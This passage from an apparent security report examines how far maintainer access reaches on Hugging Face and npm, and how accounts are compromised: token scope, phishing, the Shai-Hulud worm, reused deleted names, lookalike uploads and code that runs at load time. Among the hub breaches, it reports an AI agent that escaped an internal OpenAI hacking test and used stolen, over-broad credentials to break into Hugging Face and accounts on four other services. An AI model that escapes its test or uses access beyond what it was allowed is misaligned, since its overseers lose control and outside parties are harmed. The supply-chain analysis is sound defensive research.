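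Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation prompt, and in April 2023 the auditors marked the problem as resolved. This was reasonable for people who run the program by hand on their own computers, since they can stop when they see the warning. It did not protect the web service, which ran the same program automatically on whatever files people sent.

*Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face*, published in 2024 by the security company HiddenLayer, reported that a specially prepared model could take control of the part of the service that did the conversions, where the bot's token was kept. According to the report, an attacker with that token could have sent pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the hub. An attacker who stayed inside the service could also have altered other people's models during conversion without their noticing, and taken the tokens that users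 had to provide to convert private models.

The rule for tokens does the most harm in the last of these. If the researcher with 205 repositories had used a write token to convert one private model, the attacker could have changed all 205.

An attacker who stole the bot's own token would have gained little formal permission over other people's public models, because any user can open a pull request on a public repository. But the attacker could have opened requests under the bot's name. HiddenLayer expected maintainers to accept what looked like a security improvement from an official account, and it found that Google and Microsoft had both merged requests from the bot. One was merged into a Google image model with 3.8 million downloads in the previous month. Among the two companies' most downloaded models, those that had merged a request from the bot together had 16.3 million downloads in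 a month.

HiddenLayer also claimed that maintainers widely accept the bot's requests without dispute. Casey and colleagues collected 43,596 pull requests from the conversion tool and found that most developers ignored them. Their evidence is much broader, and HiddenLayer's claim looks wrong for the hub as a whole. Many models there have few users and perhaps nobody who still reads their pull requests. The claim may still be right about popular models, which matter most because a single merge reaches millions of downloads.

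HiddenLayer did not take the bot's token or alter anyone's model. It found no sign of tampering in the Google model but said someone else might have abused the service earlier. It told Hugging Face about the problem before publishing so that the company could shut down or protect the service, but it did not report which Hugging Face did. It also advised maintainers to check their repositories for unauthorized changes. Its broader criticism was that Hugging Face had isolated the service from its own systems but still let untrusted files run code inside an application that many people relied on. A year earlier, Trail of Bits had recommended a restricted loading mode to address this weakness.

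A narrower token would not have stopped someone from misusing the bot's name, because proposing a change takes almost no permission. The maintainer who received the request had to decide whether to accept it, and HiddenLayer noted that a person cannot tell by looking whether someone has altered a model's weights.

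## How far maintainers' access extends, as measured

The harm a stolen account could do depends on how many repositories it can change and how many people use them. Researchers have measured parts of this on Hugging Face, mostly by counting the models each user has uploaded or edited. They took the idea from work on npm, where the data included which users could publish each package.

### Reach on npm

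Zimmermann and colleagues collected the metadata of every package published on npm up to April 2018, covering 676,539 packages, 199,327 maintainers and about 4.5 million direct dependencies. They define a maintainer's reach as all packages that depend on at least one package the maintainer is allowed to publish.

Suppose a maintainer can publish two packages, *a* and *b*. Packages *x* and *y* depend on *a*, and *y* and *z* depend on *b*. The maintainer's reach is {*x*, *y*, *z*}. It includes *y* only once, and it excludes *a* and *b* because neither depends on the other.

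The study found that reach had grown quickly:

| Year | Maintainers who could affect more than 10 packages | Maintainers who could affect more than 10,000 packages |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2,152 | 59 |
| 2016 | 4,041 | 163 |
| 2017 | 6,680 | 249 |
| 2018 | 10,534 | 391 |

Some of this growth reflects the growth of npm itself, since 10,000 packages made up a smaller share of the registry in 2018 than in 2015. Still, the 391 maintainers were a serious concern. The event-stream package, which a malicious volunteer took over, had a reach of 5,466 packages, and each of the 391 could affect at least 1.8 times as many.

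To estimate what several maintainers could do together, the researchers built a group one person at a time, always adding whoever brought in the most new packages. A group of 20 maintainers chosen this way reached more than half of npm, and further additions made little difference. This procedure does not always find the best group, so fewer than 20 might be enough. The researchers also found that an average package relied on about 40 maintainers, and they estimated that vetting about 140 maintainers could halve the risk from compromised accounts.

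The average number of packages per maintainer rose from 2.5 in 2012 to almost 4.5 in 2018. Most maintainers had only a few packages, but some had more than 100. Several Microsoft developers most likely shared one of the largest accounts, types, so an account in these figures is not always one person.

### The 2022 count on Hugging Face

Jiang and colleagues counted repositories per maintainer, so their 2022 results for Hugging Face are comparable with npm's average of 4.5 packages, but not with the 391 maintainers or the group of 20. They also used different evidence, working from the commit histories of all models on the hub rather than from publishing rights.

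Jiang and colleagues plotted the number of repositories each maintainer could access as a curve, without giving an average or a maximum. The horizontal axis lists the maintainers, with marks up to 8,000, and the vertical axis shows the number of repositories on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. They concluded that a small number of maintainers had access to a disproportionate number of repositories, and that an attacker who compromised one of these accounts could influence hundreds of models.

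They drew two conclusions from the comparison with npm that do not fit together well. They took the curve's similarity to the npm results as a sign that account takeover and collusion between maintainers could also happen on model hubs. But they also suggested that models might be spread more evenly among maintainers than npm packages are, because models are more complex and cost more to develop, and that attacks on model hubs might therefore be less significant than attacks on npm. They offered this as a hypothesis and called for more measurement.

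### What commit histories leave out

Commit histories miss permissions that nobody has used, such as Dana's on 17 of her 20 repositories. They probably miss many, because maintainers rarely return to a model. *Analyzing the Evolution and Maintenance of ML Models on Hugging Face* (Castaño, Franch and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 380,000 models. The median model had three commits. The average time between commits was 52.6 days, but the median was 27 minutes. A typical maintainer seems to upload a model's files in one sitting and then leave them alone, while keeping permission to change them. A study that counted only the past month's commits would find much less activity than one that counted them all, although the permissions would be the same.

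Commit histories can also suggest access that an account never had. Castaño and colleagues found two bots, SFconvertbot and librarian-bot, among the hub's most common commit authors. SFconvertbot, the Safetensors conversion bot, submits its changes as pull requests, so its name presumably enters a repository's history when a maintainer merges one. A count of commit authors would make it look like a maintainer with some of the broadest access on Hugging Face, although it cannot change those repositories itself. The bot did not exist when Jiang and colleagues made their count in 2022, but the same error could arise with anyone whose pull requests other people had merged.

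Git records whatever name a user has set on their own computer, so one person can appear as several. Osborne, Ding and Kirk (2024), in *The AI Community Building the Future?*, searched 101,144 developer names for duplicates and merged 546, only about 0.5%, but they found 212 of the duplicate pairs by checking the 700 best-connected developers by hand. Duplicates may be more common among the busiest accounts, or the researchers may have found more of them by looking harder. Either way, a study that doesn't merge duplicates could underestimate the reach of the most important developers. Cleaning the data also changes the counts for individual models. Castaño and colleagues counted 22 authors for the language model BLOOM in November 2023, while Osborne and colleagues, who removed bots and merged names, counted 18 in October.

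Jiang and colleagues avoided one mistake by counting repositories instead of commits. Some training programs save a new version of a model at every step, and one repository in Castaño and colleagues' data had 97,237 commits. Counting commits would have made its owner look extremely active.

### Three accounts ranked three ways

A count of repositories also ignores how many people use them. Suppose that a hub has three maintainers, A, B and C:

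| Account | Repositories it can change | Repositories it has changed | Monthly downloads of all the repositories it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 3 | 20,000 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 10 million |
| C | 60 | 60 | 1 million |

The order is A, C, B by granted reach and C, A, B by exercised reach. It is B, C, A by downloads, which are a rough guide to downstream reach.

The 2022 method would rank C first and treat A, with three repositories, and B, with two, as minor accounts of about the same importance. It would leave out the 497 models that A has never modified but that a thief with A's password could alter. It would also ignore downloads, though B's two models have 500 times as many as all of A's.

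The right ranking depends on its purpose. A hub deciding which accounts most need protection would start with B, whose models average 5 million downloads a month, compared with about 17,000 for C's and 40 for A's. An administrator looking for unnecessary permissions would start with A, who could lose access to 497 repositories without any effect on A's work, whereas B has no unused permissions.

Another useful measure is the number of downloads of repositories that an account can change but does not work on. If A's three active models account for 5,000 of the 20,000 monthly downloads, restricting A to those three would protect the other 15,000. This is worth doing because it would not interfere with A's work, but it is a small improvement on a hub where B's password protects 10 million.

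Adding up downloads can overstate the number of people affected. If each of C's users downloads ten of the 60 models every month, C's 1 million downloads come from only 100,000 people. The npm formula avoids double counting by taking a union of dependents. Hugging Face's public download counts do not allow this because they do not show who made each download.

### Who owns and edits models

Later studies allow a test of the idea that models are more evenly spread than npm packages. In *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face*, Stalnaker counted 190,136 owners of 760,460 public models in July 2024. Of these owners, 61.5% had one model and three quarters had two or fewer, while the largest account had 4,610. Large companies such as Meta and OpenAI were not among the ten accounts with the most models.

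The distribution of models among Hugging Face owners looks much like that of packages among npm maintainers. On Hugging Face, 38.5% of owners had more than one model. In 2018, about 38% of npm's roughly 199,000 maintainers (more than 75,000) had more than one package. Owners averaged four models, and maintainers averaged almost 4.5 packages. The comparison is rough because an npm maintainer is a user with publishing rights, while a Hugging Face owner may be an organization with many members.

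The hypothesis probably fails because most models are not expensive to produce. People can fine-tune an existing model or quantize it, which means storing its weights less precisely to save memory. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* gives the example of a model from IBM's Granite family with 18 direct descendants, five fine-tuned and 13 quantized. Someone who automates such conversions can publish thousands of models.

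To recruit interviewees for their 2023 study, Jiang and colleagues ranked Hugging Face's paying and regular users separately by number of models and wrote to the top 50 in each group. The 12 who took part had contributed between 4 and 2,500 models each. The upper figure equals about 4% of the 63,182 packages in the study's dataset, so the researchers' earlier claim that one account could influence hundreds of models seems to understate the reach of the largest accounts.

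Few people work on a typical Hugging Face model. Castaño and colleagues found an average of 1.18 commit authors per model and a median of one, and Osborne and colleagues found that 87% of model repositories had a single contributor. For npm packages, Zimmermann and colleagues found an average of 1.35 maintainers, and *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?*, which covered 1.5 million packages, found an average of 1.7. The npm figures count everyone with publishing rights, while the Hugging Face figures count only people who have made a change, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer accounts can change a typical model than a typical package.

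Osborne and colleagues also counted developers as linked if they had committed to the same model. In their data, 89% of developers had no links. The other 10,524 had about four each on average, but one had 3,140. Since no model had more than 18 contributors, that developer must have committed to at least 185 repositories. The account could be an automated one that the researchers missed.

Castaño and colleagues used a similar network to find groups of authors who often work together. One group of about 580 authors, out of more than 100,000 on the hub, accounted for 40% of the hub's popularity. This figure may be too high, because the researchers credited each author with the full popularity of every model they had worked on, and models in the top group averaged more than eight authors. If they then added the authors' scores together, they counted most of these models several times.

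### Which accounts the downloads depend on

Downloads are far more concentrated than ownership. In October 2023 data from Osborne and colleagues, 71% of 348,181 models had no downloads, and 1% of models accounted for 99% of all downloads. If A's 500 models were typical, about 355 would have no downloads and about five would be in the top 1%.

Likes show a similar pattern. According to *Learning From the Best*, only 7% of the 967,002 Hugging Face models that were at least 180 days old and at least 300 MiB in size in February 2026 had two or more likes. But likes are a poor substitute for downloads. Among the models with at least two likes, the rank correlation between likes and downloads was 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Using likes to decide which accounts to protect would produce a rather different list than using downloads.

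*Economies of Open Intelligence* uses better data, because several of its authors work at Hugging Face and had the company's own download records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 total downloads, which made up 55% of the hub and 2.4% of downloads. Downloads were still heavily concentrated, but much less so than Osborne and colleagues found. The studies cover different periods, and automated downloads inflate raw counts.

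The researchers also took the 200 most downloaded models in each week, a total of 2,875 different models over the whole period. These accounted for 49.6% of all downloads. Hugging Face's March 2026 review of the hub gave the same percentage for the 200 most downloaded models, probably because it used this study's figure and mistook the weekly number for the total. If so, about half of all downloads went to about 0.15% of the hub's 1.88 million models, not 0.01%.

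Before late 2022, the 100 most downloaded developers received over 90% of downloads. Concentration then fell as more people began to publish models, and it started to rise again in 2025. Companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2% in 2022 and earlier to 37.0% in 2025, while individual users' share rose from 16.5% to 38.7%. This matters for security because a personal account has one owner, and that owner's password is enough to change everything in it. Organizations usually have more people who can change their models, but also more who might notice a bad change.

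Accounts that republish other people's models receive a large share of recent downloads. Three organizations, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, convert models into formats that run more efficiently. Together they had over 22% of the downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. lmstudio-community alone had 16.4%, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. People who download a converted copy depend on the security of the account that converted it, however well the original developer protects its own.

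A download of a converted model can be credited either to the original model's developer or to the account that republished it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* credits the original developer in some of its analyses, including its chart of developers' market share over time. This is reasonable for a study of economic influence, but a study of account takeover should credit the republishing account, because that account can change the files users receive.

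None of these figures measures use directly. Automated systems inflate download counts. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically downloads a small model called OPT-125M for its own tests, although few people use that model for anything else. B's 10 million downloads could include a lot of similar traffic. Counts can also understate use, according to *The ATOM Report* (2026). A company that downloads a model once and runs it for millions of customers adds only one to the count, and copies from other hubs, such as ModelScope, aren't counted. The report nevertheless found that Hugging Face downloads correlated strongly with the other available data on use, so they are enough to distinguish B from A, though not to determine exactly how many people rely on B.

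### Reach through derived models

A model hub's closest equivalent of npm's reach would be the set of models derived from those an account can change. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* provides some of the data needed to measure this. It links models to the models they came from and arranges them in family trees. The IBM model's tree has 147 members over five generations. A researcher could take all the models that one account owns, collect their descendants and count each descendant once, as Zimmermann and colleagues did with packages.

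Such a count would miss many links because it depends on publishers stating which model they started from. Stalnaker could not match 2,501 of these statements to any known model. In another 16,477 cases the publisher gave a model's name without its owner, which leaves some doubt about the source when the name is one like roberta-base, which 40 different accounts had used. npm has less of this problem because a package with a wrong dependency list will not install properly, whereas a model works just as well when its listed parent is missing or wrong.

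Stalnaker's data suggest that a model's influence through derived models usually extends beyond the original owner's account. In more than four out of five chains of derived models, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. An attacker who changed a popular base model could therefore affect what many unconnected people later build from it.

### Granted reach

None of these studies measured how many repositories each Hugging Face account has permission to change. Outsiders cannot look this up, although the hub makes commits, owners and downloads public.

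The ownership counts give a minimum for how far access extends. Someone who took over the right account could alter all 4,610 public models of the largest owner Stalnaker found. But the counts leave out repositories that people can change as members of an organization. The researcher with write access to 205 repositories, 200 of them in three organizations, would appear in Stalnaker's data as the owner of at most five models.

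Lanyado's check of leaked tokens came closer to measuring maintainers' access because it showed the roles that each token's owner held. It covered only people who had published a token by mistake, and it counted tokens and organizations, not repositories per account.

For many users, granted and exercised reach differ little or not at all. Someone who owns one model and belongs to no organization, for example, has a reach of one by either measure. The two differ most for members of large organizations that give everyone the write role, so granted reach is probably more uneven across the hub than it appears from commit histories. How much more uneven depends on how common such organizations are, and people outside Hugging Face can't easily count them.

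Hugging Face could work out the answer from its own records, and the download study is a precedent for releasing internal data in a form researchers can use. A table of how many accounts can change one, ten, 100 or 1,000 repositories would show whether cases like A are rare or common, without naming accounts that attackers could target.

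## How maintainer access falls into the wrong hands

Some attackers gain maintainer access by using access tokens that people have left in public code, or by exploiting a service that holds credentials, such as the one behind the Safetensors conversion bot. Others trick maintainers into giving up their passwords, or already belong to the organization. Someone who takes over an abandoned account name or breaks into the hub may never use a maintainer's account. How much an attacker can change depends heavily on the method.

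### Phishing and stolen sessions

In a phishing attack, a message that appears to come from a trusted service leads the maintainer to a fake login page, which sends the password to the attacker. Malicious software can also steal a session cookie, a small file in the browser that keeps the user logged in to a website. An attacker who has this file can often act as the user without a password, and may also avoid the second check that some accounts require at login, because the website has already made it.

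A stolen login usually gives more access than a stolen token. Someone who stole the login session of the researcher in the earlier example could change all 205 of the repositories that researcher could change, even if each of the researcher's fine-grained tokens was limited to one model. The thief could probably also create new tokens, which the researcher would have to find and cancel. If the account belonged to an organization's admin, the thief could give other accounts the write role. Unlike narrower tokens, narrower roles would limit this damage.

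Some temporary credentials cover much less. Hugging Face issues a short-lived pass when a user opens a private Space (an application it hosts) or one in Dev Mode, which lets developers edit a running application remotely. In *Your Space is My Zone*, Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026) studied 972,546 applications on Hugging Face and two other hubs, Replicate and ModelScope. They found 1,807 public Spaces with Dev Mode turned on, 15 of which had written these passes into logs that any user could read. A stranger with such a pass could change that application's code and take any credentials it used. If those included the researcher's write token, a pass for one application would give the stranger access to 205 repositories.

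AutoTrain, Hugging Face's official application for training models, recorded access credentials in its logs by default, and users had made 32,678 public copies of the application. Hugging Face fixed several of the problems the researchers reported and paid $2,369 in rewards, but the logs were still public when the researchers wrote their paper.

### A worm that spread through npm accounts

In September 2025 a malicious program called Shai-Hulud spread through npm by using the credentials of each developer it infected. According to CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, the program searched for credentials and sent them to the attacker. It then logged in to npm as the developer, inserted malicious code into other packages and published new versions of them. Each installation of an infected package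 could expose more credentials. The program also posted the stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories.

GitHub, which runs npm, learned of the Shai-Hulud attack on 14 September and traced it to one maintainer's compromised account, according to The Record's *CISA urges orgs to review software after 'Shai-Hulud' supply chain compromise*. SecuriTricks' *"Shai-Hulud" Worm Compromises npm Ecosystem in Supply Chain Attack* (2025) identifies phishing messages that imitated npm as the likely origin. On 16 September, Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected packages, including some from the security company CrowdStrike. A week later, CISA put the total at more than 500. Some of the increase may be infections that investigators took longer to find.

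TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm* describes the worm's targets as packages that developers "maintained or could access". The worm therefore used the access these developers had been granted, including permissions they might never have used.

A simple model shows why this matters. Let *g* be the average number of packages that one developer's credentials can change. Let *m* be the average number of new developers whose credentials the worm steals through each infected package before someone removes it. Each infected package then leads to

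*R* = *m* × *g*

newly infected packages. Suppose the worm catches one new developer for every five infected packages, so *m* = 0.2. If each developer can change 20 packages, as Dana could with her 20 repositories, *R* is 4. One infected package leads to 4 others, then 16, then 64, which makes 84 after three rounds. If each developer can change only the two packages they work on, *R* is 0.4. The same three rounds produce an average of 0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 = 0.624 new infections, and the worm dies out.

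Cutting permissions from 20 packages to two reduces the damage from a single theft by a factor of ten, and the damage from three rounds of the worm by a factor of about 135. These numbers are invented. The model overstates the spread where developers share access to the same packages, since infecting a package twice doesn't spread the worm further. It may understate the spread if the worm reaches one of the few accounts with access to hundreds of packages.

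GitHub removed the 500 compromised packages it had identified, and npm tightened its rules for publishing from a developer's own computer, including by requiring two-factor authentication. CISA advised developers to replace all their credentials and use phishing-resistant multifactor authentication. A worm on a model hub would face an extra obstacle because it could not spread through weights-only files such as Safetensors.

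### Former members and malicious insiders

A person who leaves an organization keeps their role until an administrator removes it. Even if the former member means no harm, an attacker who takes over the account gets the same permissions, and its owner may be less likely to notice. Such accounts could be common on Hugging Face, where maintainers rarely return to a model.

Old access accumulates when nobody removes the accounts of people who leave. In the example organization with 30 members and 200 repositories, suppose five members leave and are replaced each year. After four years, 20 former members still have access. If everyone has the write role, the old accounts add 20 × 200 = 4,000 unneeded member-repository pairs. If the organization instead uses five teams with 40 repositories each, the old accounts add 20 × 40 = 800. Narrow roles therefore also limit the effect of forgetting to remove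 people.

Removing a member from an organization stops that person's tokens from changing its repositories, but it doesn't stop tokens that belong to other accounts. A former member who kept a copy of a shared service account's token could use it until an administrator revoked it. The former member also keeps control of any model in their personal account, even if the company paid for the work. Linking resource groups to a staff directory prevents some of these mistakes.

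A malicious insider already has valid credentials, so the hub accepts their changes as legitimate. They can damage only the models they can write to, but the organization-wide write role covers all of them. An admin can do more lasting harm by giving a role to an outside account, which keeps its access after the organization dismisses the admin.

Commit histories may discourage insiders from making malicious changes, since a change made through someone's own account carries that person's name. But an insider can claim that someone stole their password or access token and made the change, and the commit alone may not disprove this. The organization would need other evidence, such as a record of where the login came from.

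No published study counts how many former organization members still have write access on Hugging Face. Lanyado's check of leaked tokens did not show whether the tokens' owners still worked for the organizations they belonged to.

### Abandoned account names

A model's name on Hugging Face combines its owner's account name with the model's own name. After a user or organization deletes an account, anyone can register the account name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined what happens to programs that still request models by the old names.

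The effect on users depends on what the original owner did before deleting the account:

| | The owner deletes the account and its models | The owner moves the models to a new account, then deletes the old one |
|---|---|---|
| Request for the old name before a stranger registers it | Fails | Hugging Face redirects it to the new address |
| Request after a stranger recreates the account and the model | Returns the stranger's model | Returns the stranger's model |
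| What users notice before the change | The model stops working | Nothing |

The second case is more dangerous because the redirect keeps old programs working, so their developers have no reason to update the name. If a stranger then registers the old name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect.

A stranger who registers a deleted account's name gains none of the original account's permissions and cannot change models that have moved elsewhere. But that one registration lets them reuse every model name under the old account. If an organization merged with another company, moved its 20 models and deleted its account, one person could recreate all 20 old addresses. The damage would then depend on how many people still use those addresses, not on the roles the organization had assigned to its members.

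To test the risk, Saraf and Balassiano looked at Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that offers models from Hugging Face. They found models that Google listed as verified even though their owners' accounts no longer existed. After they registered one of the account names and uploaded their own model, Vertex AI deployed it and ran their code in a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. They repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and gained the permissions of the system running the model, which gave them a starting point inside the customer's Azure environment. They removed the harmful code from both models after the tests.

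The Palo Alto Networks researchers also found names that a stranger could register in thousands of open-source projects, some of them popular, and in several models on Google's Kaggle. These findings show that the problem is widespread, but not how many people it puts at risk, because the researchers did not publish an exact number and found reusable names in documentation and example notebooks as well as in programs that deploy models. The company also sells services that address the problem. The two cloud tests are stronger evidence, because the researchers ran their own code under someone else's model name.

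Since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025, Google has checked daily for models whose owners have disappeared and has blocked their deployment on Vertex AI. The researchers also informed Microsoft and Hugging Face, but in September 2025 they wrote that the underlying risk remained.

Gu and colleagues, whose data run from September 2024 to December 2025, also found that Hugging Face lets people reuse deleted account names. They found that the temporary pass for a private Space remains valid for up to 24 hours, even if its owner deletes the Space and the account. If someone else then registers the same account name and creates a Space with the same name, the holder of the old pass can still enter the new Space and, in Dev Mode, could change its code.

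An attacker would have to guess which names a victim was about to use. The researchers found 8,462 organizations with at least one Space, and 4,329 of them shared a name with an organization on GitHub. Within these organizations, 515 of 10,548 Spaces (4.9%) had the same name as a GitHub repository. The account name is therefore often easy to guess, but the full name is much harder. The researchers concluded that the attack is feasible. That seems right for a determined attacker with a particular target, but the figures suggest that most guesses would fail.

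A stranger can also claim the web address of some deleted Spaces. Visitors to any website that still embeds such a Space would then see the stranger's content. Using a search engine for web code, the team found 152 websites that embedded Spaces, nine of which were vulnerable in this way. They regard nine as a minimum because the search could not cover the whole web. They contacted eight of the sites. They also recommended that hubs restrict the reuse of important names, as GitHub does. Neither publication reports that Hugging Face had stopped releasing deleted names.

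### Breaches of the hub itself

An intruder inside the hub's systems may find credentials for many users at once, or credentials that give direct access to repositories. The roles an organization assigns do not restrict the hub's own services, so even careful administrators depend on the hub's security.

Hugging Face disclosed on 31 May 2024, according to BTW Media, that a breach of its Spaces platform may have exposed some secrets (the passwords, keys and tokens that users store for their applications). It emailed the users whose tokens it revoked, reported the incident to law enforcement and data protection authorities, and began protecting stored secrets with a key management service, a separate system for guarding encryption keys. The number of users affected remained unconfirmed, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform*.

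Gu and colleagues found that 132,853 Spaces used 253,755 such secrets, though many belong to other services and would not let anyone change a model. The danger to model repositories depends on how many repositories the stolen tokens can change. An intruder who took 100 fine-grained tokens, each for one model, could change at most 100 repositories. With 100 write tokens that could each change 20 repositories, the intruder could change up to 2,000.

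In July 2026 an intruder got into Hugging Face's production systems through the software that processes datasets. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that the intruder had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces, and no problems in the software it publishes. The company closed the way in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to rotate (replace) their tokens and review recent activity on their accounts.

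The intruder was an AI agent that had escaped from an internal OpenAI test of its hacking abilities. OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its models were involved (Fortune, 2026). On 27 July Hugging Face published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), which reconstructs about 17,600 of the agent's actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces its summary. Hugging Face believed the agent was trying to steal the test's solutions. The agent reached Hugging Face's source control, where the company keeps its own code. The only customer content it accessed was five datasets that appeared to relate to the test, and no other public models, datasets or Spaces were affected.

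*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that the company later corrected how long it said the campaign lasted and how it described the datasets. The company's finding on public models was the same on 16 and 27 July. That finding covers what the agent did, not whether the stolen credentials would have allowed it to change models.

Overly broad permissions inside Hugging Face seem to have helped the agent. *Not the Coyote, but the Road Runner*, an analysis by Akamai, which sells security services, breaks the attack into seven steps, one of which was finding a credential "scoped to everything instead of to one thing". A model maintainer's write token carries a similar risk on a smaller scale.

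OpenAI acknowledged that its models had also used exposed credentials to enter four ordinary accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face breach, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The models used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the other two.

### Confirmed takeovers on model hubs

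Published reports contain no confirmed case of an attacker using a maintainer's stolen account to make a malicious change to an existing model on a hub. They also don't describe any worm that spread from account to account on a hub, as Shai-Hulud did on npm. None of the published Hugging Face incidents is confirmed as sabotage by a former member or current insider.

Researchers have shown that several of these attacks would work, as Lanyado's team did with the Llama 2 organization and Saraf and Balassiano did with two cloud services. The researchers were demonstrating permission problems and did not intend to harm users, so their tests are not evidence that an attacker has used these methods.

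Gu and colleagues identified 27 applications with hidden backdoors, some more than a year old. Hubs had removed eight of them by the time the researchers wrote. At least one backdoor had spread because another user chose to copy the application, so the attacker did not need to take over that user's account.

The lack of confirmed takeovers is only modest evidence that they are rare. Shai-Hulud was easy to notice because it posted stolen credentials in public repositories that bore its name. Someone who used a stolen account to alter a model's weights could be much harder to notice, and an owner who never returned to the model might not see the new commit. But the most popular models have many users who might notice a change, and Hugging Face looked for tampering after the July breach and found none. Attackers may also have little need to steal an account when they can create their own.

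### Lookalike uploads

On an open hub, anyone can register a name that resembles a well-known organization's and upload a malicious model. Security companies call this namesquatting or typosquatting, and Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes it on Hugging Face. The attacker needs no access to the organization being imitated, so narrowing its members' permissions would not prevent the attack. The attacker also starts without the organization's users and must persuade people to choose the wrong repository.

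According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the account Open-OSS published a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. The repository copied the real model's description almost word for word and contained a program that stole data from Windows computers. It reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, before Hugging Face disabled it. Someone probably inflated the download count to make the repository look trustworthy, so it isn't a reliable count of victims. Investigators found six more repositories with a similar program under a different account.

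Another attacker used an AI agent. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on research by the security company JFrog, reports that a new account uploaded a fake Llama model containing a credential-stealing program on 24 November 2026. Five hours later the account returned under another name with a second malicious model, which triggered no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached a real victim.

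Lookalikes can still lead to account takeovers. The fake Privacy Filter stole browser data, which may have included the files that keep people logged in. If a victim maintained models on Hugging Face, the attacker could have gained that person's access to every organization they belonged to.

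## What write access lets someone change, and how the change reaches users

Someone who takes over a maintainer's account can alter every file in the repositories that account can write to. Hugging Face's roles apply to whole repositories, so a colleague given write access to correct the documentation can also replace the weights. The harm depends on which files the attacker alters and what users' software does with them.

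| Part of the repository | What a malicious change could cause | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Custom code | The attacker's program runs on the user's computer | When the user loads the model with custom code allowed |
| Pickle files | The attacker's program runs on the user's computer | When the user loads the file without restrictions |
| Configuration | The model fails or behaves differently; flawed software may also run the attacker's program | When the user loads the model |
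| Chat template | The model receives hidden instructions | When the user sends a message |
| Weights | The model gives worse answers, or misbehaves only on certain inputs | When the user runs the model |
| Documentation | Users follow harmful instructions | When someone acts on them |
| The repository's name or existence | Programs stop working or receive a different model | When a program next requests the model |

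### Custom code and configuration

Software libraries already contain the code for common model designs, so most repositories need only weights and a configuration file, which lists settings such as the number of layers. A developer who invents a new design has to publish Python code with the weights, or every user would have to write it themselves. Hugging Face's transformers library runs this code only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. The code then has the same permissions as any program the user runs, so it can read their files and any access tokens stored in them.

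Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, measured how many models on five hubs come with code that runs at loading. They counted a repository if it had the hub's custom-code tag or contained a file whose name the libraries recognize as code to run at loading. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they counted every repository.

| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Automatic malware scanning |
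|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Yes |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | None documented, but maintainers review submissions |

The shares are small, but they don't reflect how often each model is downloaded, and the well-known language model DeepSeek-R1 is among the models with custom code. The total probably includes some models twice, because OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from other sites.

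An attacker who took over one of these repositories would have an advantage over a stranger with a new model, because the repository's users have already turned on the setting to run its legitimate code. If they request the latest version, the attacker's code would run without any further decision from them.

The researchers also identified the Python files that could run during loading, 67,009 of 128,487, and checked them with three programs that find insecure code. Each program flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories. These figures indicate careless programming more than malice. On Hugging Face, 78% of the findings from one program, Bandit, were for a single low-severity coding habit. A fourth program, YARA, searches for patterns found in known malware. It matched 7% of the repositories, but 83% of its matches were for a 3D-drawing file format.

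Many people misunderstand the setting. In a study of 612 forum posts, bug reports and proposed code changes, some users thought it only let the library read information about a model, and others confused it with choosing a version.

The setting has also failed. In July 2026 the security company Zafran published three flaws in diffusers, a Hugging Face library with about seven million downloads a month. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*, the flaws let a repository run code on the computers of people who had not allowed it. One flaw involved a change to the configuration file. Zafran noted that an attacker could make such a change in a popular repository, reverse it quickly and still affect some users. Hugging Face had fixed the flaws in May, but the fix protects only people who update the library.

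Even without a flaw of this kind, a bad configuration can stop a model from loading or make its output useless.

### Pickle files and other formats

Python's pickle format saves an object, such as a trained model, as a list of instructions for rebuilding it. When a user loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions. Some create numbers or lists, while others find a function by name and call it. Developers need function calls to restore complicated objects, but the format does not limit which functions a file can call. A malicious file can therefore start any program that the user could start as soon as the user loads the model, even if they never run it.

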